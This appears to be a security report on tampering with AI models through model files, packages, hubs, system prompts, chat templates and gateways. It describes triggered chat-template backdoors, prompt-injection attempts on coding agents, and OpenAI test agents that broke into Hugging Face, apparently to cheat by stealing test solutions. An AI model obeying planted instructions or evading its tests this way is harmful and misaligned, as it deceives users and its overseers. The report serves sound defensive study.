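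Fickling, the scanner that Trail of Bits extended in September 2025, uses an allowlist that permits only functions known to be safe. Its makers built the list from 3,000 popular files. In their own test, it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. It also caught every malicious file in a test by Digregorio and colleagues, but it blocked more than a third of the clean ones.

The choice of files probably explains much of this gap. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked almost the same number of clean models, and all 95 came from four libraries: two for image recognition, one for audio and one for text. It loaded every model from the other twelve libraries. A firm that uses only mainstream language models may therefore see few rejections, while a firm that works with image detectors may find the tool unusable until it extends the list. Qin and colleagues report an even worse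 false-alarm rate for Fickling, 99.5%, but they used its narrow default list, so their result is weak evidence about the list made for AI models.

**Learned scanners.** SafePickle compares how often each type of instruction occurs in a file with the patterns in known clean and malicious files. In its makers' own collection, it caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the clean ones. In the collection in the table, which it had not seen in training, it wrongly flagged 39.2% of the clean files, and PickleScan did better on both detection and false alarms. The other scanners could not handle the nine test files that Ohayon and colleagues rebuilt from the work of Liu and colleagues, but SafePickle recognized all nine. It may be more useful alongside other scanners than as a replacement for them.

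Ohayon and colleagues' comparisons with rival scanners call for some caution. The team reports that ModelScan flagged all the clean files in the shared collection, whereas Kellas and colleagues and Digregorio and colleagues both found that it flagged 6.3% of them.

DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, determines what a file would do without running the dangerous parts, then uses a language model to check whether those actions are part of normally rebuilding a model. On their benchmark, it processed every file, missed no malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the clean ones. The results depend heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack.

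A restricted loader enforces its list while the file is loading, so the user doesn't have to interpret a warning. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, has turned its restricted loader on by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories containing only pickle models, or 15.4%, held at least one file that the loader would reject. Other researchers, including Ohayon and colleagues, often misreport this as 15% of the files on Hugging Face. The share of all files must be much lower.

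Those 219 repositories still had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The makers of Flair, a text-processing library, switched the restriction off so that their models would load, so only the scanners protect its users. PickleBall is designed to avoid this problem. It analyses each library's source code and permits only what the library's models need. It blocked 51 clean models, compared with 95 for PyTorch's loader. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, but they knew of no such attack.

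RE-MOAT, the system that Digregorio and colleagues used in their large search, runs the model and raises an alarm if the model does something unexpected. They dispute the 26.2% in the table because the 21 files the system missed did no damage to the computer, and 18 of them only printed a message or did something similar. By their own labels, RE-MOAT made no mistakes.

Scanners and restricted loaders check which functions a file calls, so they are as likely to stop added code that rewrites a weight as code that steals a password. RE-MOAT detects malicious code by its effects on the computer, so it may miss a Sleepy Pickle attack that only changes the model in memory. For a firm worried about altered answers, a strict loader is therefore a better choice than a monitor like RE-MOAT, even though the monitor has a lower false-alarm rate.

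### What moving to safetensors solves

In 2024, Trail of Bits called pickle scanning and restricted loading ineffective against dedicated attackers. A year later it released a tool that does both, but it still mainly advises avoiding pickle and using a format such as safetensors. This has become easier. In April 2026, safetensors moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, and the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* quotes the safetensors maintainers' hope for a safe format "everywhere by default".

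Storing weights in a safetensors file prevents attacks like Sleepy Pickle, which need the loader to follow instructions, because the file contains none. But a model often comes with other files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (2026) examines code that publishers ship with a model and that runs during loading, whatever format the weights are in. GGUF files also hold data, but the chat template inside them can change the instructions the model receives. In early 2025, researchers also disclosed a flaw that let files in Keras's supposedly safe format run code, even with the framework's safe mode on.

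Safetensors also stores whatever weights it is given, so the edited models in the previous section would load from it without warning. Converting a suspicious pickle file to safetensors doesn't necessarily clean it either. If the conversion program loads the file without restrictions, the hidden code runs first and may alter the weights, which the program then saves. Safetensors can't store replaced functions, so the conversion would remove them. But a false claim about bleach written into the weights would remain, and a scanner that looks for malicious code would find none in the new file.

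## Do poisoned software packages and breached model hubs change how models behave?

A safe file format keeps code out of the weights file, but the firm still needs software to load and run the model, and other people wrote most of it. In 2025 and 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into several popular AI packages, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face. These intrusions exposed many passwords and keys. Nobody has reported that any of them altered a model's answers, although whoever tampered with an Amazon product in 2025 was trying to give instructions to a coding agent.

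### What a package can reach

A package runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, and Python does not isolate packages from one another. Even a package installed for a minor job, such as formatting logs, can usually read and change anything the main program holds in memory. How it could affect a model depends on where it runs.

| Where the package runs | What it can read | What it could change |
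|---|---|---|
| Training job | Training data, weights, checkpoints, storage keys | The data, or the weights that the job saves |
| Inference server, which runs the finished model | Weights in memory, prompts, answers | The weights in memory, the prompts or the answers |
| Model gateway, which passes requests to models and returns their answers | Prompts, answers, keys for every AI provider the firm uses | The prompts, the answers, or the choice of model |

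Tampering in a training job lasts longest, because the job saves the altered weights and deleting the package doesn't repair them. On an inference server, a package could tamper with the model as Trail of Bits did with code hidden in a model file, but the firm could undo the damage by installing clean software and reloading the model. A gateway usually holds no weights, but a compromised one could still add an instruction to any request that passes through it, including requests to closed models whose weights outsiders can't alter.

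A gateway can accidentally change a model's input without anyone noticing at first. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used open-source gateway of the same name, reported that two versions released in July 2026 moved the system messages in some requests to a different position. The answers stayed correct. The only change customers noticed was that their daily spending had doubled or tripled, because the provider could no longer reuse work from earlier requests. The fault lasted six days. An attacker who added one sentence to each request might not affect the bill enough for anyone to investigate.

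Malicious code has to run before it can do any of this. In May 2026, attackers poisoned the official Python package of the AI company Mistral, but LiteLLM's users were safe because the gateway contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads that package. Avoiding a package is not always enough. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft found malware in an October 2026 release of LiteLLM that ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. A training job on such a machine could have run it. A firm can limit the damage by giving each job its own environment, with only the files and keys that the job needs.

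### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python packages. They did not change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, and neither release had a counterpart there. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) points out that somebody who read the public code would have found nothing wrong. Mozilla.ai, which published that article, offers a competing gateway, but LiteLLM's own account matches the article on this point.

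The attackers probably got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that their release system ran the vulnerability scanner Trivy without specifying a version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. The compromised copy ran in the same environment as the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so it could read them.

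According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both releases then searched users' machines for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted what they found and sent it to a server that did not belong to the company. One also tried to spread to other machines and to install a persistent backdoor.

A bug led to the malware's discovery by making it start so many copies of itself that an engineer's computer crashed. The engineer worked at FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its own product, and was running a Cursor plugin that installed LiteLLM automatically as a dependency. FutureSearch traced the crash to the package with help from Claude Code and reported it to PyPI, according to its account, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

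*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* suggests that without this bug the malware might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. That may be too pessimistic, because someone reported telnyx, another package that attackers poisoned after the Trivy compromise, within two hours (PyPI, *Incident Report*, 2026). But the LiteLLM case may have put people on alert by then, so the telnyx case doesn't establish how quickly someone would have noticed the LiteLLM malware without the bug.

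Firms whose build instructions specified an exact, older version of LiteLLM were safe. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run bundle of software, were safe for the same reason. A hash helped only if the firm had recorded it before the attack. After the attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, with the public source code and found them clean. The same comparison would have immediately exposed the two malicious releases, but few users run it before installing an update.

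### How many users the malware reached

The early estimates differ mainly on how long the releases were available. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI reports more than 119,000 in two hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. The download rates are similar, at about 1,000 a minute from FutureSearch's figures and 800 from PyPI's. PyPI's longer period is probably right, because PyPI runs the registry and removed the releases itself.

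Neither figure is a count of victims, because a build system may download the same package many times, and the code in one of the releases ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. FutureSearch counted 23,142 downloads of the other release through pip, Python's standard installer, and says the malware ran during installation in each case. Many of those users may not have known they had LiteLLM. Of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on it directly, 88% would have accepted a malicious release.

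Later estimates grew as people repeated them. In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced that more than 2,500 organisations "may have been potentially affected" by the incident, and it linked the exposure to 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs. eSecurity Planet left out "may" and "potentially" in its headline, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

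CloudSEK's pipeline figure looks doubtful because it is almost the same as the number of files in an archive found by another security company, Hudson Rock. eSecurity Planet also reports that this archive held 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were data dumps from build machines. Somebody may have counted each file as a pipeline. The number of organisations has better support, since Hudson Rock tied the dumps to 2,488 business domains. But if both companies worked from the same archive, neither has independently confirmed the other's result.

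### Whether the malware changed any answers

Neither LiteLLM nor FutureSearch describes any code in the March releases that edited prompts, answers or weights. This is fairly good evidence that the releases contained no such code, because people took the malware apart to see what it did. It is weaker evidence about machines where the malware installed a backdoor, since the attackers could have run other code there later. LiteLLM advised users to look for a particular file and for traffic to two web addresses, but neither check would reveal a changed prompt.

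As with the malicious model files, theft was probably more profitable than tampering. Within about four and a half hours of the October release being uploaded, somebody was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Martin reports that the security company Wiz recognized this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. These criminals want the models to work normally, so they have no reason to tamper with them.

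A package that changes a model's behaviour might take longer to discover than these thefts did. Malware that steals secrets has to send them somewhere, and a firm that monitors its network may notice the traffic. A package that only added a sentence to each prompt would not need to send data to an attacker.

### From stolen credentials to an altered model

Stolen credentials could still lead to an altered model later, though this is an inference, since there is no public report of it happening after either LiteLLM compromise. If the firm's build system installed one of the March releases, the attackers might hold a key to the storage where the firm keeps its tuned coding assistant, or a token for publishing models under the firm's name. If the key allows changes, they could replace the checkpoint or rewrite the system prompt. The firm could end up running the altered assistant months after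 deleting the malicious package.

The first half of this route, the poisoning of software packages, is well documented. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing tokens from developers, use them to poison more packages, and then steal tokens from the people who install those packages. This has happened to LiteLLM twice. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the October compromise to a key in a file that LiteLLM accidentally published on 27 May. Staff quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to reach an internal tool, which held a token with full control over the company's GitHub repositories.

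On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times. The company had started signing its container images after the March attack, but that could not help here because its own system had signed the malicious version. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to speed up releases, though Jensen and Wang think the attacker had enough access to remove it anyway.

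More than four months passed between the leak and the first known use of the key. If somebody used an old leaked credential to replace a model, the firm might find it very hard to trace the replacement to the leak. PyPI recommends short-lived credentials for publishing packages, since a thief can use a long-lived token until somebody revokes it.

A stolen credential's usefulness for altering a model depends on what it gives access to. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the October malware copied AI providers' keys from the gateway's own database. Someone with such a key can send requests to a provider's model and run up charges, but normally can't edit the model's weights. Keys to cloud storage and source code are more dangerous, and both LiteLLM compromises exposed those too. But when the October attacker explored LiteLLM's internal systems,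 the main target was tokens for using models. On this evidence, the attackers had, or could easily have got, the access needed to alter some firms' models, but they seem to have wanted free computing power. A government might instead use the same credentials to corrupt a coding assistant inside a rival's company.

### An attempt to give orders to a coding agent

The tampered release of Amazon Q Developer in July 2025 had a different target. Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers can add to their code editor as an extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker got hold of an access token with more permissions than necessary and used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

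Tenable's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217*, describes code designed to call the command-line version of the assistant. The attacker was trying to direct an agent that already had access to programmers' machines. The security vendor Nudge Security says the injected commands could have threatened users' files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the commands from reaching the agent, and AWS concluded that they had changed nothing in any customer's environment.

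This is the only one of these incidents in which someone is known to have tried to change an AI system's behaviour. The attack would have changed the agent's instructions but not its weights. The instructions never reached the agent, so we don't know whether it would have obeyed them. A well-trained agent might have refused an obviously destructive request.

Statements that companies make in the first days after an incident, including reassuring ones, deserve some caution. On 23 July 2025, AWS described an attempted change to the code that had affected no users, but two days later it said that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. Nobody was harmed in either account, but the difference matters to a firm deciding whether to check its own machines. LiteLLM also admitted that some of its early statements about the October attack were wrong or incomplete.

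### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A breach of a model hub could be much worse than a look-alike upload such as PoisonGPT. An intruder who can write to the hub's storage could replace a popular model under its real publisher's name, so users couldn't detect the swap by spotting a misspelled name.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. According to the summary of a detailed timeline that the company published later, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents also moved into the systems that manage Hugging Face's source code and opened five customer datasets that seemed to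 be connected with the test. Hugging Face believes that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (web applications hosted on the site). It also checked its container images and published packages and called them "verified clean". Many people use Hugging Face's packages to load models, so a change to the packages could affect models that the intruders never touched.

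The company rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials that the agents had reached. OpenAI later found some credentials in its own investigation and asked the company to revoke them, but they no longer worked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This makes it less likely that anyone could later use those credentials to alter a model.

"No evidence of tampering" is reassuring only to the extent that Hugging Face would have found tampering if there had been any. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days and compared the agents' logs with the site's own records. Replacing a public model would probably have left a trace in one or the other. The agents also appear to have been looking for test solutions, and altering a model would not have helped them find any. In its later timeline, Hugging Face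 stated outright that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages had been affected.

Hugging Face saw no sign that the agents had changed a model, but this doesn't prove that they didn't, or that they lacked the access to do so. Investigators could study only the actions they recovered, and they deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted commands. In its July disclosure, the company did not explain how it had checked the public models. The most convincing check would be to compare the hash of every public file with a record from before 9 July, the date of the first recovered action, provided that the agents could not have edited the record.

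## What happens when system prompts or chat templates are altered?

Altering a system prompt or chat template can redirect a model without changing its weights. Whoever tampered with Amazon Q tried to redirect a coding agent with new instructions but failed because of a syntax error, while others have succeeded. In May 2025 somebody rewrote a public chatbot's system prompt, and in November 2026 a researcher found models on Hugging Face whose chat templates inserted hidden instructions into the conversation.

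### How a model's input is put together

When one of the firm's programmers asks for a login page, the serving stack (the software and hardware that run the model) uses the chat template to combine the request with the system prompt and the earlier conversation. The template adds markers that show which parts come from the system, the user and the assistant.

Fogel and colleagues explain that language models have no built-in understanding of conversational roles and depend on the markers used in training to identify who wrote what. Developers train models to give the system's instructions more weight than the user's, so that operators can set rules users can't cancel. An intruder's instruction gets the same weight if it is placed in the system prompt, and a model that follows instructions well will probably follow it too.

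Defences against prompt injection don't help much when a system prompt or chat template has been altered. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the defences try to stop the model from following them. An altered system prompt or template puts the instruction where legitimate ones normally appear, and the model is trained to follow instructions placed there.

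Restoring the original text repairs the model's behaviour, since new conversations then start from the same input as before. But any vulnerable code the assistant already wrote stays in the firm's products. Old conversations also contain the bad replies, which the model reads again if somebody continues the conversation.

### An unauthorised change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that when users asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, or about a baseball player's salary, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. xAI said the new text had directed Grok to give a specific response on a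 political topic.

According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), a New York Times reporter was the first to document the pattern, on the same day. Users who complained got an apology and then more text about South Africa. The change was easy to spot because it affected questions on unrelated subjects. It would have been much less noticeable if the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, because users would have seen just a slanted answer to a political question.

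Grok's explanations were unreliable evidence. Some users got replies stating that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but CNBC got a denial when it asked whether Grok was programmed to promote the idea.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes a statement from xAI that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The company did not say who had done it. It restored the prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. The extra checks address the cause most directly, since a review that somebody can skip catches honest mistakes but not tampering. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare versions, but it helps only if Grok actually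 receives the published text.

On 15 May, Grok's answers cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. By 21 May, it was answering questions about both the Holocaust and South Africa from mainstream academic sources. This is what one would expect if only the prompt had changed.

In an earlier incident, in February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer even after xAI removed the instruction. It suspects xAI was adjusting the model in other ways, such as fine-tuning. Grok also has live internet access, so the material it was reading may have changed. If restoring a prompt doesn't restore the behaviour, investigators should look for a second cause.

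### An authorised change with similar results

Grok misbehaved again in July 2025, after changes that xAI had made itself. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to the new instruction, which xAI removed that day.

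xAI later gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. On the night of 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions, and these stayed live for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three passages, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, hateful ones included, when it should have declined to join in.

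None of the three is the line NPR had identified. Both explanations could be partly right, and the timing doesn't settle the question, because xAI removed the line on the same day it took Grok's replies offline. The episode shows an advantage of prompt text over weights, since engineers could test individual sentences and, within days, name the ones they thought responsible.

xAI did not report that anyone had bypassed a review in July. Its staff had the authority to make both changes, although nobody seems to have intended the old instructions to return. So the May incident was a breach of integrity, and the July one was mainly bad judgement or bad engineering. The answers gave no hint of this. In both months Grok suddenly started posting extreme political material, sometimes without any prompting, and stopped after xAI changed the text. If anything, the July replies were worse.

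To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs a record of who changed the text and who approved it. xAI holds those records, so the public has to rely on its account of which change was unauthorised, and a company has an obvious reason to call an embarrassing change unauthorised.

The July case also shows that guarding the system prompt alone is not enough. If xAI's explanation is right, other code added the harmful lines, so comparing only the stored prompt with an approved copy could have missed them. A firm should also check the instructions in the final prompt sent to the model, including any text its software has added.

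Outsiders can sometimes reach a system prompt too. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by the company CodeWall broke into Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that in less than two hours the agent gained access that would have let it rewrite 95 system prompts. In The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them silently, without deploying new software. Comparing the live prompts with a copy kept elsewhere would reveal such a change. Nobody has reported an altered prompt, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* records that McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours and found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data.

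### How an altered template waits for a trigger

A GGUF file stores its chat template in a table of settings that comes before the weights. Anyone who republishes the file can use ordinary tools to replace the template without changing the weights. Models in other formats, including safetensors, have the same kind of template in a separate file, so choosing a safe format for the weights doesn't remove the risk.

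The alterations that Fogel and colleagues studied add fewer than ten lines to a chat template, which sometimes has hundreds. If the latest user message doesn't contain the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text from the conversation as the genuine one. If it does, the altered template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of that text, ahead even of the operator's system prompt.

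Without the trigger, the model has the same weights and receives the same input as in an unaltered system, so no number of ordinary test questions will reveal a difference. By contrast, even the careful weight edits described earlier caused small differences on ordinary text.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with one billion to 72 billion parameters. In the main test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions under each of four conditions, with the genuine or the altered template and with or without the trigger. In other tests, the aim was to make the model insert an attacker's web address into its answers, or to make an agent carry out an attacker's task.

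| Test | Models | Result without the trigger | Result with the altered template and the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | Average of 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's address appears openly | Average across models | about 0% | 90% |
| Attacker's address appears in a hidden comment | Average across models | about 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's address appears in encoded form | Average across models | about 0% | 67% |
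| Agent achieves the attacker's goal (AgentDojo benchmark) | GPT-OSS-20B | at most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| Same | Mistral-8B | at most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| Same | Qwen3-8B | at most 0.8% | 19.2% |

Using only the trigger or only the altered template changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Since the altered template has no effect without the trigger, that small shift probably comes from the extra words in the question. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. One model said that Tesla moved to the United States in 1881 instead of 1884, an error that a user who didn't already know the date would have no reason to suspect.

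The paper's summary says that the models inserted the address more than 80% of the time, but the encoded version did not reach that rate. The claim that the attack works on four inference engines (the programs that run a model) is based on tests of three of the 18 models. Their results differed between engines by less than five percentage points on average. This is enough to be convincing, because each engine runs the template before it runs the model.

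Two demonstrations used widely installed agent software. In one, a shopping agent sent test card details to the researchers' server in all four trials in which it reached the checkout, then completed the purchase normally. In the other, a coding agent preparing a web application for release added a script the developer hadn't asked for and didn't mention the script in its explanation. These demonstrations show that the attack can work in real software, but each had too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

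Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, but this is only a correlation, and their detailed results only partly support it. Larger models generally follow instructions better, and among the Llama models, accuracy with the trigger fell from 19.2% for the smallest to 0.2% for the largest. But Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly with the trigger, far more than older models of a similar size.

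Qwen3-8B was also the hardest agent to hijack. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to how the model reasons rather than to any safety property, because it often ran out of space before it finished thinking. In other failed hijacks, however, its reasoning dealt only with the user's task, which users might reasonably call resistance even if nobody designed it.

**Defences inside the agent.** One of the benchmarks' defences, marking outside material so that the model can recognize it as untrusted, made no measurable difference. Another, warning the model against injected instructions, cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2% in a second benchmark, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

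### Altered templates on Hugging Face

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. Two of its researchers also worked on the study by Fogel and colleagues, who had told Hugging Face about the problem that June. Hugging Face decided this was not a vulnerability in its system. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, said users were responsible for deciding which models to trust. The researchers later uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face and then removed them. Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning because they look for malware and unsafe code, not instructions to a model.

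On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Although the title refers to "victims", Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The number of computers the malware infected is unknown.

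Unlike the malicious pickle files found earlier on the hub, these files were designed to change the model's answers. Each contained a Windows program for stealing passwords and controlling the computer, stored where model software never reads. The template included an instruction for the model to start every reply with a command that would unpack and run the program. Loading the model did no harm unless somebody ran the command. The two models from the larger campaign accounted for 1,946 of the downloads.

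The other three models targeted coding agents. If the user's message contained a certain pair of everyday words, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. This worked only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent had permission to carry it out. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The attackers changed the answers to infect computers, and in the larger campaign they made little effort to hide the change. That campaign put a strange command at the top of every reply, which was about as noticeable as Grok's remarks on South Africa. The triggered template was better hidden, but its trigger was so common that an ordinary test conversation might well have set it off.

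The low count of five models out of 3.27 million is a minimum. Düzgün's scan examined the templates as text without running them, and Fogel and colleagues warn that a careful attacker can disguise a template's logic from this kind of inspection.

### Why the late change mattered

The attackers behind the larger campaign uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. On 26 November they replaced both templates twice. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that anyone who had downloaded the files earlier got the hidden program but not the instruction that would activate it.

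A reviewer who read the templates when they were first uploaded would have found nothing wrong. The repository would have kept its approval after the contents changed, and by then the models' download counts made them look trustworthy. A hub that checks each model only at publication can't catch this. It has to scan every new version, including the instructions in the template.

A firm can protect itself from later changes by downloading a fixed revision. Hugging Face gives each version of a repository its own identifier, which a user can specify to get that version instead of the latest one. If the firm had reviewed the version of 24 November and kept using it, the new template would never have reached its assistant. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) recommends recording the revision and the file's hash, distributing that file within the firm, and reviewing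 each new version before anyone uses it. A GGUF file contains its template, so editing the template changes the hash even if the weights stay the same.

Pinning a model to one revision protects the user only if someone has reviewed that revision first. Someone who pinned the 24 November version without checking the whole file would have kept the malware, and someone who first downloaded the model on 27 November and pinned that version would have kept the malicious template. Pillar Security also warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one, so the firm using the model needs to inspect the file itself.

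The simplest check is to compare the file's template with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale because many organisations customize their templates for good reasons, and every customization would raise an alarm. But a firm with a few models would only have to read a few lines of text. The check may also be more practical for a hub than they suggest. They counted only 3,130 different templates among all the GGUF files on Hugging Face, so a hub could review each one once and then review only new ones.

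The firm can also ignore the template in the file and supply one it has reviewed, as ThreatRoundup advises. This removes the hidden instruction without changing the weights, but the attached malware stays on the disk.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found that day that Ollama, another site for downloading models, still offered one of the files. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it, because its hash matched the one Malspark had published. Taking a model off a hub also doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

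### Gateways that alter requests or replies

Even if the firm controls its prompts and templates, a gateway can change the text on its way to or from the model. Many firms and individuals use gateways (also called relays or routers) run by other companies, often because they are cheaper or offer models that are unavailable locally. Encryption doesn't prevent tampering by the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the user's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the gateway can read every prompt and reply before passing it on.

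An attacker who alters replies rather than prompts doesn't need the model to obey, because the gateway can replace an answer after the model writes it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* and found that one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Two routers used methods to avoid detection, such as tampering only under certain conditions. The paper also reports that no AI provider uses cryptography to guarantee that a reply reaches the user as the model wrote it.

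An altered reply gives a chatbot user bad text, but an agent may act on it immediately. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) passed altered replies to four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They prepared 400 malicious examples and varied how well the alterations blended in with the original reply. Without added safeguards, none of the agents resisted any of the four types of alteration. Restricting which commands an agent can run, or having another language model review the replies, helped but did not solve the problem.

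This result is weak evidence about the quality of the models behind the agents, because the researchers assumed the provider's reply was honest and then changed it. The agents failed because they could not tell the provider's text from the gateway's.

Even a gateway with an honest operator can become dangerous if an attacker breaks into it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes flaws that let an ordinary user of the LiteLLM gateway become its administrator, and shows that a compromised gateway could insert actions into the replies coding agents receive.

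In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 relays. They screened 3,332 replies to ordinary coding and setup requests and confirmed no malicious insertions. This doesn't contradict the findings of Liu and colleagues, who mostly tested free routers from public communities. Wu and colleagues chose relays with English-language sites, public prices and payment by card or PayPal, which probably excluded many of the worst. They also sent only single, harmless requests, so they would have missed a relay that tampered only in longer conversations or when a valuable credential appeared.

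The researchers found signs that some relays were not passing everything on faithfully. In the first round of tests, four relays returned requests to use tools even though tools were switched off. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, none did. Nine of the 20 relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official service's for at least one model. The cause could be a cheaper model, changed settings or added instructions, but the answers alone can't show which.

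The token counts are the closest thing to evidence of rewritten prompts. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Even 4,200 extra tokens would leave room for a hidden system prompt several pages long. But a relay can also report a false count, and one of the five charged for the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had added text or misreported the counts, because customers never see what a relay sends to the model.

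## Can an approved weights file still give a corrupted model in use?

Suppose a firm runs its coding assistant on its own machines to avoid untrustworthy relays, reviews the system prompt and chat template, checks the hash of the weights, and tests the model thoroughly. The model may still behave differently once programmers start using it, because other files and programs determine how text becomes numbers, which calculations the model performs, and how precisely a chip carries them out.

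What a system uses can differ from what somebody checked, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model that an auditor tests on one type of chip and a customer runs on another.

A matching hash can mean that the weights are the same as the developer's original, or only that they are the same as the copy the firm tested. The table shows what each comparison would detect if the hash covered only the weights.

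| Where the attack takes effect | What the attacker changes | Compared with the developer's original | Compared with the tested copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The table that converts between text and numbers | Match | Match |
| Computational graph | The list of calculations | Match | Match |
| Quantization | The full-precision weights, before publication | Differ | Match, until the firm rounds them |
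| Compilation | The weights, before publication | Differ | Match |
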